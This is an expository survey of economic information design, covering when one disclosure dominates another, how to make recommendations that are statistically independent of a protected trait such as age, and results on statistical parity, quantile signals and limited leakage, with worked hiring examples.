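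Kairouz and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. Mutual information is maximised by a two-message disclosure when the limit is strict, and by the many-state version of randomised response, in which each message favours one state, when it is loose. They call these disclosures "universally optimal", but their results hold for particular measures, such as mutual information, and do not extend to every decision problem. For example, with three equally likely states, randomised response is never best for the agent who has to name a false state, however loose the limit. If odds may move by a factor of m, she fails with probability 1/(m + 2) under randomised response, and with probability 1/(2m + 1) if each message counts against one state.

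### Least upper bounds

When two permitted disclosures are incomparable, we can ask how much more information would satisfy everyone who prefers either one. A *least upper bound* of two experiments dominates both, and every other experiment that dominates both also dominates it.

With two states, any two experiments have a least upper bound. At each cut-off, this bound gives the employer the larger of her expected payoffs from the two experiments. The larger of two convex functions is convex, and some experiment produces these payoffs.

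Exam A fails half of the unqualified applicants and passes everyone else, while exam B passes half of the qualified applicants and fails everyone else. Their least upper bound is the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2, which gives an employer the same information as seeing both results. Passing both exams proves that an applicant is qualified, failing both proves the opposite, and passing only exam A leaves the probability of being qualified at 1/2.

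Seeing both results is usually more informative than the least upper bound. The least upper bound of two identical noisy tests is the noisy test itself, but two independent runs are better than one for the agent with the quadratic score. The bound is what a decision maker can be sure of if she doesn't know how the two results are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves this for two states.

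In one example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90 per cent of Covid cases and 50 per cent of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50 per cent of Covid cases and 90 per cent of flu cases. Treating only patients who cough is worth 8.5 on average, and treating only those without a fever is worth 6.5. If the correlation between the symptoms is unknown, no rule that combines them can guarantee more than 8.5. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, basing the Covid treatment on cough and the flu treatment on fever guarantees a total of 17, while basing both on the same symptom guarantees only 15.

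A least upper bound may exist without being permitted. Each of the two exams carries 0.31 bits, and their least upper bound carries 0.5 bits, so a budget of 0.31 bits permits both exams but not the bound. A rule that the guesser may be right at most 75 per cent of the time permits both exams and the bound. For the noisy test and the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 0.1887, the least upper bound has posteriors of 0, 0.31, 0.69 and 1. It carries 0.28 bits, which exceeds the budget of 0.19 bits.

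With three states, a least upper bound may not exist. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this with two experiments, X and Y. With equal priors, X has posteriors (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), and Y has the same posteriors with the 2/3 and 1/3 swapped. Both X and Y dominate three tests, one for each state, which return "yes" with probability 5/6 in that state and 1/3 in the other two.

If the three tests had a least upper bound, both X and Y would dominate it, so any hiring rates an employer could achieve with the bound would also be achievable with X and with Y. The rates achievable with each of X and Y form a solid with triangular faces, whose corners all come from the three tests or from ignoring them, so the bound would have to achieve every rate in this solid and no others. But the set of rates achievable with an experiment never has a triangular face, because each of its flat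 faces is symmetric about its centre. So the three tests have no least upper bound. Some pair of experiments must lack one too, because if every pair had one, we could take the least upper bound of two of the tests, and then the least upper bound of that and the third test, to get one for all three.

With two states, a closed set that contains every garbling of its members has a greatest disclosure exactly when it also contains the least upper bound of every pair. With three or more states, two permitted disclosures may have several incomparable minimal upper bounds, and a rule may permit some of them and forbid the rest.

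## What is the best disclosure about a yes-or-no state that hides a correlated trait?

A *private disclosure* is statistically independent of a given sensitive trait, so someone who sees the message learns nothing about the trait. Full disclosure is not private if the trait is correlated with the state. For two states, He and colleagues prove that one private disclosure dominates all the others, however many values the trait has and however strongly it is correlated with the state. With three or more states, a dominant private disclosure may not exist.

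### Why ignoring the trait does not hide it

Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and half are over fifty. Three quarters of the older applicants are qualified, but only one quarter of the younger ones are. Age is then a signal about qualification that is right with probability 3/4, like the noisy test.

A recommender who tries to hide age by never looking at it can still reveal it. If she gives every applicant the noisy test and reports the result, an older applicant gets "high" with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, and a younger one with probability 3/8. An employer who sees "high" therefore raises the probability that the applicant is over fifty from 1/2 to 5/8.

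The test's errors don't depend on age, so the result and the applicant's age are independent given the qualification. They are still correlated overall, because both are correlated with the qualification. A private disclosure has to make each message equally common among older and younger applicants. Since the two groups have different shares of qualified people, the recommender can make an informative disclosure private only by treating the groups differently.

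### The recipe

Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given the trait. In the example, p is 3/4 for older applicants and 1/4 for younger ones. The recommender knows both the trait and the qualification, and reports a random number x:

- If the applicant is qualified, she draws x uniformly from the interval between 1 − p and 1.
- If the applicant is unqualified, she draws x uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 − p.

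x is independent of the trait because it has the same distribution for every value of the trait. Among applicants with a given trait value, a share p are qualified, and the recipe spreads them evenly over an interval of length p. The remaining 1 − p are unqualified, and the recipe spreads them evenly over an interval of length 1 − p. The density is 1 on both intervals, so x is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the trait value.

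We can also think of x as a percentile rank. Within each trait group, the recommender places the qualified applicants above the unqualified ones, breaks ties at random, and reports each applicant's rank within the group. Every group has the same distribution of ranks. Strack and Yang (2024) build the more general theory in *Privacy-Preserving Signals* on disclosures of this kind, which they call quantile signals.

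In the example, the recipe gives the following result.

| Number x | Probability | Older applicants | Younger applicants | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3/4 | 1/4 | all qualified | all qualified | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 | all qualified | all unqualified | 1/2 |
| Below 1/4 | 1/4 | all unqualified | all unqualified | 0 |

The employer's posterior is the same throughout each row, so three messages are enough: "qualified", "unqualified" and silence. For the employer, this disclosure is the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2. The recommender always reveals whether an applicant is qualified if the applicant is younger and qualified or older and unqualified, because these combinations go against the correlation. For all other applicants, she reveals it with probability 1/3.

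The same calculation works for any trait that matches the state with probability a, where the two states are equally likely and a is at least 1/2. The top and bottom intervals each have length 1 − a, so the best private disclosure is the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 2(1 − a). The recommender can reveal the state 80 per cent of the time if a is 0.6, but only 20 per cent of the time if a is 0.9.

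Under this experiment, a decision maker learns the state with probability r and otherwise stays at the prior. Her expected gain is therefore r times the gain from full disclosure, whatever her decision problem. When a is 3/4, hiding the trait halves every decision maker's gain from full disclosure.

If the recommender replaces silence with a fair coin toss, which has nothing to do with age, the result is a private version of the noisy test. An employer who only guesses whether the applicant is qualified is still right 75 per cent of the time, but an employer with a cut-off of 0.9 loses her whole gain of 0.025.

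### Why no private disclosure does better

Suppose an employer hires after certain messages, which have a total probability of b. If the disclosure is private, she hires a share b of the applicants in every trait group. In a group where a share p are qualified, the applicants who are both hired and qualified make up at most min(p, b) of the group, because they cannot outnumber either the hired or the qualified.

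With the recipe, the employer can hire everyone whose number is above 1 − b, which is again a share b of every group. The qualified applicants in each group have the numbers above 1 − p, so those who are both hired and qualified make up exactly min(p, b) of the group. The recipe therefore reaches the upper limit in every group, for every b.

If the employer hires a share b of all applicants and a share g of all applicants are qualified hires, her expected payoff is

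g(1 − t) − (b − g)t = g − tb.

With the recipe, she can hire the same share of people as with any other private disclosure and get at least as many qualified ones. The recipe is therefore at least as good at every cut-off t, which is enough for Blackwell dominance when there are two states.

In the example, an employer who hires a quarter of the applicants gets only qualified people. If she hires half, her qualified hires make up 1/2 of the older group and 1/4 of the younger group. Together they are 3/8 of all applicants, so three quarters of her hires are qualified. If she hires three quarters of the applicants, she gets every qualified one.

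One disclosure can reach all these limits because the best quarter of applicants lies inside the best half, which lies inside the best three quarters. When there are only two states, all employers rank applicants in the same order, and those with lower cut-offs hire further down the list.

### Conjugate distributions

He and colleagues express the best private disclosure in terms of the distribution of p. Let F(y) be the share of applicants whose trait gives them a p of at most y, and let F⁻¹(x) be the smallest y for which F(y) is at least x. The *conjugate* of F is

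F̂(x) = 1 − F⁻¹(1 − x).

The graph of F̂ is the graph of F reflected across the diagonal from the top left corner of the unit square to the bottom right. The theorem is that the posteriors of the best private disclosure have the distribution F̂.

This formula follows from how x determines the posterior. An applicant with the number x is qualified if p is above 1 − x and unqualified if p is below it. Since x is independent of the trait, the posterior after x is the share of all applicants whose p is above 1 − x, which is 1 − F(1 − x). This is at most q when x is at most 1 − F⁻¹(1 − q), apart from ties, which don't affect the probabilities. Since x is uniform, that happens with probability 1 − F⁻¹(1 − q), which is F̂(q).

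One of their examples has three possible values of p. We can read it as three age groups that make up 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the applicants, with qualification rates of 10, 40 and 60 per cent. Overall, 44 per cent of applicants are qualified. The recipe gives four messages:

| Number x | Probability | Groups whose members are qualified | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0.1 | all three | 1 |
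| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | second and third | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | third only | 0.5 |
| Below 0.4 | 0.4 | none | 0 |

The reflection turns gaps between qualification rates into message probabilities, and group shares into gaps between posteriors. The gap of 0.3 between the rates 0.1 and 0.4 becomes the probability of the second message. The first group's share of 0.2 becomes the gap between the posteriors 0.8 and 1. If the trait leads to k different values of p, those values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into at most k + 1 gaps, so the best private disclosure needs at most k + 1 messages.

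When the trait works like the noisy test, the best private disclosure is the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2. Reflecting a graph twice gives back the original, so the conjugate of F̂ is F. The noisy test is therefore the best private disclosure when the secret is the result of a confidential investigation that reveals the state half the time and otherwise finds nothing.

He and colleagues also prove that if one trait is more informative about the state than another, in Blackwell's sense, then the best disclosure that hides the first trait is less informative than the best one that hides the second. This applies when a protected attribute, such as health, is added to a list that already includes age. A disclosure that is independent of age and health together is also independent of age alone, so adding health can only shrink the set of private disclosures. The best disclosure stays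 equally informative if health is unrelated to qualification among people of the same age, because then nobody's p changes.

The conjugate also gives a formula for what the best private disclosure is worth. If U is a decision maker's value function, her expected payoff is

∫ U(1 − F(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This is just the average of U over the posteriors 1 − F(1 − x), with x uniform. It uses only the distribution of p, so we can calculate what privacy costs a particular decision maker without constructing the disclosure. For the three age groups, the employer with a cut-off of 0.6 can expect 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. Full disclosure would give her 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176.

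### How much information is left

There is also a simple upper limit on the mutual information between a private disclosure and the state:

information from the disclosure + information from the trait ≤ entropy of the state.

Because the trait and the disclosure are independent, someone who already knows the trait learns at least as much about the state from the disclosure as someone who doesn't. Together, the trait and the disclosure therefore provide at least as much information about the state as the sum of what each provides alone, and no more than the state's entropy.

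In the example with two age groups, the entropy of the applicant's qualification is 1 bit and age provides 0.19 bits, so a private disclosure can provide at most 0.81 bits. The best one provides 0.5. The remaining 0.31 bits are available only to someone who has both the message and the applicant's age, which together determine the qualification.

For two states, He and colleagues prove that the inequality is always strict unless the trait reveals either everything about the state or nothing. They compare the loss to cutting a pie with a blunt knife, which wastes some of the pie. Their sharper inequality subtracts from the right-hand side a multiple of the product of the two amounts of information. In this example it lowers the limit only from 0.81 to 0.80, so it explains little of the shortfall. The payoff formula gives the exact value.

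A similar limit holds for the quadratic score. Age improves the expected score by 1/16 and the best private disclosure improves it by 1/8, while full disclosure would improve it by 1/4. He and colleagues prove this limit differently. Two independent signals cause uncorrelated changes in belief, so the expected squares of those changes add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. The researchers do not know of any other decision problem with such a limit.

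When the decision is to guess the state, the separate gains from two independent signals can add up to more than the gain from full disclosure. In one of their examples, the states are equally likely and a signal leads to a posterior of about 0.71 (exactly, the square root of 1/2) with probability 0.71, and otherwise to a posterior of 0. This distribution is its own conjugate, so two independent signals can both have it. Each signal raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 79 per cent. The two gains add up to 59 percentage points, although full disclosure would raise the chance by only 50. Mutual information, by contrast, has a fixed total that the trait and the disclosure must share.

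### The route through geometry

The original proof is longer but also applies to more than two independent signals. It starts by drawing a unit square with the trait, rescaled to be uniform, on the horizontal axis and the disclosure on the vertical axis. Each point is black if the state is 1 there and white if it is 0. The posterior probability that the state is 1, given a trait value, is the length of the black part of the vertical line at that value. Likewise, given a message, it is the length of the black part of the horizontal line at that message.

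Such a picture requires the trait and the disclosure together to determine the state. If they don't, He and colleagues use secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, to split the remaining randomness into two parts. Each part is uninformative alone, but both together determine the state. Attaching one part to each signal changes nobody's posteriors.

A black region is a *set of uniqueness* if no other region has the same black length on every horizontal and vertical line. Kevin He and colleagues prove that, if the two signals must stay uncorrelated, neither can become more informative without the other becoming less informative exactly when the picture is equivalent to one whose black region is a set of uniqueness.

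The private version of the noisy test shows how an improvement is possible when the region is not a set of uniqueness. In its picture, one quarter is black, the opposite quarter is white, and the other two are half black. We can colour each half-black quarter as a two-by-two chessboard. Swapping black and white on one of these chessboards keeps the black length of every horizontal and vertical line the same, so the region is not a set of uniqueness.

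The chessboard's colours therefore do not affect either posterior, and we could set the state by a coin toss throughout the two mixed quarters, with heads for state 1 and tails for state 0. The toss is independent of the trait and of the message, but it is informative about the state, so adding its result to the message makes the disclosure more informative and keeps it private.

The mathematician George Lorentz characterised the sets of uniqueness in the plane in 1949. A region is *upward-closed* if all the points above and to the right of any black point are also black. Lorentz's result implies that a region is a set of uniqueness exactly when its black lengths along each axis have the same distribution as those of some upward-closed region. The edge of an upward-closed region is a single falling curve. The two distributions of posteriors are conjugates because both come from reading this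 curve, each along a different axis.

A given trait fixes one of the two distributions, so the other must be its conjugate, and all undominated private disclosures are equivalent. Every private disclosure is either undominated or dominated by an undominated one, so the conjugate disclosure dominates or is equivalent to every other. With three or more mutually independent signals, the region must still be equivalent to an upward-closed one, but not every upward-closed region is a set of uniqueness.

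### One recommendation for every employer

A single agency can serve every employer with the same three messages. In the example with two age groups, an employer with a cut-off of 0.6 hires only those labelled "qualified", who are a quarter of each age group. An employer with a cut-off of 0.4 also hires those the agency says nothing about, so she hires three quarters of each group. Neither employer would do better with a private disclosure designed for her cut-off.

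This also means that the agency does not have to choose whose interests to favour, as it would under a limit on mutual information. The result also applies to a credit-rating company that must not reveal a borrower's health. He and colleagues also mention a government that wants to publish intelligence about a weapons facility without revealing anything about its source, who may live nearby.

The guarantee covers employers who know only the message and the overall statistics. An employer who also sees the applicant's age, as most do at an interview, can infer the qualification from silence, because the older applicants with that message are all qualified and the younger ones are all unqualified. Anyone who knows both a quantile signal and the trait knows the state exactly, and *Privacy-Constrained Signals* uses this property to explain why such a signal cannot be made more informative. The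 employer who sees ages therefore has full disclosure, and will hire three quarters of the older applicants and one quarter of the younger ones.

The recipe hides the applicant's age from an employer who has only the message, but it makes later evidence about his qualification more revealing. Suppose she hires someone after silence and then learns from his work whether he is qualified. He must be over fifty if he is qualified and younger if he isn't. Without any recommendation, learning whether he was qualified would have let her guess whether he was over fifty with a 75 per cent chance of being right. The message and the qualification together carry 0.5 bits of information about age, compared with 0.19 bits for the qualification alone.

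### Equal rates and unequal treatment

Requiring a disclosure to be private is mathematically identical to requiring *statistical parity*, a fairness criterion under which recommendations have the same distribution in every protected group. The theorem therefore also identifies the most informative recommendation system that satisfies statistical parity when the state is binary. He et al. describe the criterion as close in spirit to disparate impact in US law, which concerns substantial differences in outcomes between protected groups.

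Parity between groups does not mean that people with the same qualification get the same treatment. These are the probabilities of each message in the example:

| Applicant | "Qualified" | Silence | "Unqualified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, older | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Qualified, younger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified, older | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unqualified, younger | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The recommender can call only a quarter of each group "qualified". That quarter includes every qualified younger applicant but only a third of the qualified older ones, because the older group has more qualified people. An employer who hires only applicants called "qualified" therefore turns away the other two-thirds of the qualified older applicants.

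Every informative private disclosure treats some equally qualified people differently because of the trait. Suppose instead that a message had the same probability h for all qualified applicants and the same probability l for all unqualified ones, whatever their age. Its overall probability in a group would be ph + (1 − p)l, where p is the share of the group that is qualified. Privacy requires this probability to be the same in every group. If p differs between groups, that is possible only when h = l, and then the message is uninformative about the qualification.

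A recommender could confine the inequality to unqualified applicants. For example, she could give "high" to every qualified applicant, to two thirds of the unqualified younger applicants and to none of the unqualified older ones. Three quarters of each age group would then get "high". This disclosure is a garbling of the recipe's, because it merges "qualified" with silence. It suits an employer who wants to miss no qualified applicant, but an employer with a cut-off above 2/3 has no use for it, since only two thirds of those labelled "high" are qualified.

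The recipe also requires the recommender to use the protected trait openly. A ban on this would leave her with something like the age-blind noisy test, which is not private. He and colleagues cite the common view that such bans can make discrimination worse, because other attributes can stand in for the protected one. Statistical parity restricts the recommendations themselves, so it also rules out indirect discrimination through correlated attributes.

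### What the recommender has to know

The recipe requires the recommender to know each applicant's true qualification, which few recommenders do. He and colleagues point out that, by a later theorem of Strack and Yang, a recommender with only noisy information about a binary state also has a private disclosure that dominates all her others. She estimates the probability that each applicant is qualified, using everything she knows, including the trait. She then ranks the applicants within each trait group by this estimate, breaking ties at random, and reports each applicant's percentile rank in the group.

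The earlier proof needs only a small change. An employer who hires a share b of each group gets the most qualified people by taking those with the highest estimates in each group, and the percentile ranks let her do this for every b. The recommender cannot identify better candidates for any employer, because she knows nothing about who is qualified beyond these estimates.

Suppose the recommender in the example knows each applicant's age and the result of the noisy test, whose errors are unrelated to age. Her estimates are as follows.

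| Age group | After "high" | After "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.9, for 5/8 of the group | 0.5, for 3/8 of the group |
| Younger | 0.5, for 3/8 of the group | 0.1, for 5/8 of the group |

The top 3/8 of each group contains older applicants with an estimate of 0.9 and younger ones with an estimate of 0.5, so the employer's posterior is 0.7. The next quarter contains older applicants at 0.9 and younger ones at 0.1, for a posterior of 0.5. The bottom 3/8 contains older applicants at 0.5 and younger ones at 0.1, for a posterior of 0.3. An employer who uses these ranks to guess whether an applicant is qualified is right 65 per cent of the time. She would be right 75 per cent of the time with the test result itself, but the test result is not private. A recommender who knew the qualifications could help her guess correctly 75 per cent of the time and still hide the applicants' ages.

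She also has to know the correlation between the trait and the state. Suppose she believes that 75 per cent of older applicants are qualified, but the true figure is 60 per cent. The three-message recipe then gives "unqualified" to 40 per cent of older applicants and 25 per cent of younger ones, so that message raises the probability that the applicant is over fifty from 50 to about 62 per cent. Ranking applicants within a large pool hides the trait even if her estimates are wrong, because the ranks have the same distribution in every group. Wrong estimates only make the recommendation less informative.

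## Does a single best private disclosure survive more states or some leakage?

The theorem for two states fails with three. In a counterexample by He and colleagues, two decision makers can want completely different private disclosures even though the trait has only two values. With two states and a two-valued trait, a greatest disclosure still exists when the rule allows some leakage about the trait.

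### A counterexample with three states

Suppose applicants have low, middling or high ability, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Half are under fifty. The younger applicants are equally likely to have low or middling ability, and the older ones are equally likely to have middling or high ability.

A recommender who knows each applicant's ability and age can use the following four messages, for any number b between 0 and 1/2.

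| Message | Younger recipients | Older recipients | Probability | Posterior (low, middling, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low or middling" | low | middling | b | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| "middling or high" | middling | high | b | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| "low or high" | low | high | 1/2 − b | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| "middling" | middling | middling | 1/2 − b | (0, 1, 0) |

For example, a younger applicant with low ability gets "low or middling" with probability 2b and "low or high" otherwise. Each message is equally common in the two age groups, so the disclosure is private for every b.

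Suppose one employer guesses whether the applicant's ability is middling and gets 1 if she is correct. She is certain after either of the last two messages and right half the time after either of the first two, so she is right with probability 1 − b. A second employer bets on one end of the ability scale. She wins 1 if the ability is at that end, loses 1 if it is at the opposite end, and gets 0 if it is middling. She expects 1/2 after either of the first two messages and 0 after the others, so she earns b on average.

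The first employer does as well as she would with full disclosure when b = 0, and the second does when b = 1/2. In each case the other employer gains nothing. A private disclosure that was best for both would have to reveal to the first employer whether ability is middling and, when it is not, reveal to the second whether it is low or high. That is full disclosure, which is not private because it reveals the age of everyone with low or high ability, so there is no greatest private disclosure.

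The agent with the quadratic score would choose b = 0. So would an agent who values mutual information, because the disclosure carries 1 − b bits. But the disclosure with b = 0 is worthless to the second employer.

The family contains every undominated private disclosure. *Vector Balancing in Convex Order* (Ercan, 2026) proves that a recommender can refine any private disclosure, without revealing the trait, until the message and the trait together determine the state. In this example, each refined message then pairs one ability level for younger applicants with one for older applicants. Only four such pairs are possible, and once b is chosen, the shares of each ability level in the two groups determine the pairs' probabilities. Every private disclosure is therefore a garbling of some member of the family. The two employers' payoffs add to 1 under every member, so no member dominates another.

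To prove that the members are undominated, He and colleagues use a different argument, which extends their theory of sets of uniqueness. In their unit square, the regions for low and high ability are both sets of uniqueness. This fixes the middling region, which is the rest of the square, even though it need not be a set of uniqueness itself.

Any decision maker's expected payoff is linear in b, because b affects only the probabilities of the four posteriors. Either b = 0 or b = 1/2 is therefore best for any given decision maker. The recommender needs to consider only these two disclosures, but she has to know which employer she is serving to choose between them.

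### Why the proof for two states fails

The proof for two states relies on all employers ranking applicants in the same order. With three states, employers may disagree about the order.

Both employers in the example want to split each age group in half. The first wants the middling applicants of both ages on one side. The second wants the younger middling applicants on the same side as the older applicants with high ability. A recommender can publish either split without revealing anything about age. But if she published both, anyone on the two sides just described would have to be a younger applicant with middling ability. The other three combinations are just as revealing, so the two private messages together disclose everyone's ability and age.

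### When a greatest private disclosure exists

He et al. had no simple characterisation for three or more states and left the problem to future research. In September 2026, Ercan settled whether a single best private disclosure exists, in a long paper mostly about choosing plus and minus signs for vectors so that their sum stays small.

Suppose the recommender sees both the state and the trait. Each value of the trait has a distribution of the state among people with that value. Ercan proves that a greatest private disclosure exists exactly when the distributions that leave the state uncertain are all the same or all lie on the same two states. The result holds for any number of states, including infinitely many.

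With only two states, every remaining distribution lies on those two, so a greatest private disclosure always exists, as He and colleagues proved. In the counterexample, younger applicants have low or middling ability and older applicants have middling or high ability. These distributions differ and do not lie on the same two states, so no greatest private disclosure exists.

A stronger correlation can restore agreement. Suppose all older applicants have high ability, while younger ones are still equally likely to have low or middling ability. Then only the younger group's distribution remains after the discarding, so the condition holds. The recommender sends message A to younger applicants with low ability and message B to younger applicants with middling ability, and she tosses a fair coin to choose a message for each older applicant. The posteriors are (1/2, 0, 1/2) after A and (0, 1/2,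 1/2) after B. No private disclosure can do better, because every message must leave the probability that the applicant is older at 1/2, and this disclosure already distinguishes perfectly among the younger applicants.

However, a small change can end this agreement. If one older applicant in a thousand has middling ability, the older group's distribution is no longer certain and no greatest disclosure exists, although the undominated disclosures differ only slightly.

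When the remaining distributions share two states, the recommender can use the recipe for a yes-or-no state in those groups. She gives everyone else a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which hides their trait without adding information.

To see why nothing else works, consider two trait values and a disclosure that Ercan's method has refined. Each message pairs a state x in the first group with a state y in the second. Suppose an agent assigns a number to each state and wants to predict it with the smallest squared error. Her predictions are most spread out, and so most accurate, when high numbers in one group share messages with high numbers in the other. So if the disclosure uses the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), and x has a higher number than x′, y must not have a lower number than y′.

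A greatest disclosure has to meet this condition for every assignment of numbers. Some assignment of −1, 0 and 1 violates it unless the two pairs have the same first state, have the same second state, or each match a state with itself. This leaves three possibilities: every state is paired with itself, in which case the two distributions are the same; the state is certain in one of the groups; or both groups have the same two possible states.

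In the counterexample, the pairs "low with high" and "middling with middling" violate the condition for an agent who scores ability as −1, 0 or 1. The pairs "low with middling" and "middling with high" violate it for an agent who predicts whether ability is middling. Every private disclosure in the counterexample must use at least one of these four pairs, so it violates the condition for at least one of the two agents.

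The argument also gives a finite test. There are 3ⁿ ways to assign −1, 0 or 1 to each of n states. Ercan proves that a private disclosure is greatest exactly when it minimises the squared prediction error for every such assignment.

The conflict can arise even when both groups include all three ability levels, as an example from Ercan shows. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older applicants. The probabilities of low, middling and high ability are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for younger applicants, and 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for older ones. One employer predicts ability, scored as −1, 0 or 1. Another predicts whether ability is middling, scored as 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

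| Private disclosure | Squared error, ability | Squared error, whether middling |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the first employer | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Best for the second employer | 1/3 | 0 |

The decision makers' errors would add up to 1/6 if each had her favourite disclosure, but they add up to at least 1/3 under any single private disclosure.

If the state varies continuously at every value of the trait, a greatest private disclosure exists only when the state and the trait are independent. Suppose productivity is the sum of an age effect and a personal effect, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/2. Productivity then depends on age, so no greatest private disclosure exists. The recommender can still report the personal effect, which compares the applicant with others of the same age. This explains half of the variance in productivity, the most any private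 disclosure can explain.

She could instead reverse the sign of the personal effect whenever the age effect is negative. The result is also independent of age, because the personal effect is symmetric around 0. It is useless for predicting whether productivity is high or low, but a large positive value means the two effects reinforce each other, so it helps an employer who wants to know how far productivity is from the average. By Ercan's formulas, it explains 57 per cent of the variance in squared productivity, compared with 25 per cent for the personal effect. Any private disclosure that predicts productivity as well as the personal effect does is equivalent to it, so no private disclosure is best for predicting both productivity and its distance from the average.

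### If the recommender sees only the state

A recommender who does not see the trait cannot treat equally able people differently because of it. She has fewer private disclosures to choose from, and one of them may be best for every decision maker even when a better-informed recommender would have no such disclosure.

In the three-state counterexample, every low-ability applicant is younger, every high-ability applicant is older, and middling ability is uninformative about age. To keep age hidden, a recommender who sees only ability must keep the probabilities of low and high ability equal after every message. The permitted posteriors therefore form a segment from (0, 1, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2). Because a segment is a simplex, this recommender has a greatest private disclosure, as Ercan notes. That disclosure is the member of the family with b = 0, and it reports whether ability is middling.

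If she also learns the applicants' ages, she can still use every disclosure she could before, so no employer has to be worse off. But the employer who bets on one end of the scale now wants b = 1/2, so the employers no longer agree on a single best disclosure.

A recommender who sees only the state may also have no single best disclosure. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and three quarters of applicants in states 1 and 2 are older, compared with one quarter in states 3 and 4. Every private message must therefore leave the total probability of states 1 and 2 at 1/2. The recommender can use one message for states 1 and 3 and another for states 2 and 4, or one for states 1 and 4 and another for states 2 and 3. The permitted posteriors form a square, and neither disclosure dominates the other.

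The two kinds of recommender can differ even more when the state is continuous. If productivity and age are jointly normal and correlated, a recommender who sees only productivity has no informative private disclosure. If productivity also has an independent component that is uniform over an interval of length 1, the digits after the decimal point in total productivity are uniformly distributed at every age, so she can report them without revealing anything about age. Ercan proves that this is her greatest private disclosure, and its mutual information with productivity is infinite. A recommender who also sees age still has no greatest disclosure, because productivity is correlated with age and continuous at every age.

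### What the undominated disclosures look like

Strack and Yang prove that, whether or not a greatest private disclosure exists, a disclosure is private exactly when it is a garbling of a reordered quantile signal. The quantile signal reports an applicant's percentile rank within his trait group. To reorder it, the recommender rearranges each group's list separately, cutting it into pieces if necessary. Each group's numbers are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the reported number stays independent of the trait.

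In the counterexample, suppose the recommender lists younger applicants with low ability before those with middling ability, and older applicants with middling ability before those with high ability. Reporting applicants' positions on these lists gives the disclosure with b = 1/2. Reversing the older group's list gives b = 0. For values in between, she divides the older group's list into four consecutive pieces of lengths b, 1/2 − b, 1/2 − b and b, containing applicants with middling, high, middling and high ability, respectively.

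Every undominated private disclosure is therefore equivalent to a reordered quantile signal, but some of these signals are useless to an employer who cares only about the state. Suppose again that three quarters of the older applicants are qualified and one quarter of the younger ones. If the recommender lists qualified applicants first in the younger group and last in the older group, younger qualified and older unqualified applicants get numbers below 1/4, and the rest get numbers above 1/4. The posterior probability that an applicant is qualified is 1/2 in both cases, so the employer learns nothing, although someone who also knew the applicant's age could use the number to work out whether the applicant is qualified.

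When employers disagree about which private disclosure is best, the recommender can still find the best one for a particular employer. In their working paper, Strack and Yang treat private disclosures as couplings, which are ways of matching the members of one trait group with those of another. With two groups of equal size and finitely many states, each pair of states leads to a posterior that gives each state probability 1/2, or probability 1 if the two states are the same. The employer's value function gives the value of each pair, and a linear program chooses the pairs' probabilities, subject to the known distribution of states in each group. With three states, there are at most nine pairs. Yang and Yang extend this work to a sender who must reveal nothing further about the trait once some information is public.

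### Allowing a limited amount of leakage

*Inferentially-Private Private Information* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) relaxes complete privacy by letting a message multiply the odds between two trait values by at most m. Setting m to 1 allows no leakage.

They prove that if the trait has two values, one permitted disclosure dominates all the others, and it needs at most four messages. They mention only this restriction in their abstract, but in their model they also assume that the state has two values. That assumption matters because the trait also has two values in the three-state counterexample.

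Suppose again that half of the applicants are over fifty, with three quarters of the older applicants and one quarter of the younger ones qualified. For a twofold limit, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives these messages:

| Message | Share of older applicants | Share of younger applicants | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, all qualified | 1/4, all qualified | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6, all qualified | 1/12, all unqualified | 2/3 |
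| 3 | 1/12, all qualified | 1/6, all unqualified | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4, all unqualified | 1/2, all unqualified | 0 |

Each message is exactly twice as common in one age group as in the other. The recommender now reveals the qualification of three quarters of the applicants, compared with half under complete privacy. She gives weak evidence about the rest, rather than none.

A recommender with a leakage allowance wants to use it to give message 1 to as many qualified older applicants as possible and message 4 to as many unqualified younger ones as possible. Wang and colleagues prove that she can maximize both shares at once, and that the resulting disclosure is best for every convex value function. If the two aims had conflicted, employers with high and low cut-offs would have wanted different disclosures.

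In this example, an employer who guesses an applicant's qualification is right with probability 1/4 + m/(m + 1), for any limit m between 1 and 3. If she guesses his age from the same message, she is right with probability m/(m + 1).

| Limit on odds of age | Right about qualification | Right about age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete privacy) | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 67% |
| 3 (full disclosure) | 100% | 75% |

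Each additional percentage point of accuracy about qualification therefore reduces accuracy about age by one percentage point. With other qualification rates, the limit may restrict what the recommender can say about one of the two states but not the other, and three messages are then enough.

Wang and colleagues also prove that any limit m above 1, however strict, can raise a decision maker's payoff by an arbitrarily large amount compared with complete privacy. Their proof makes the gain large by scaling up the payoffs, so the proportional gain can still be small. In their example, the value of the information is multiplied by (m + 1)/2, so a limit of 1.1 raises it by only 5 per cent.

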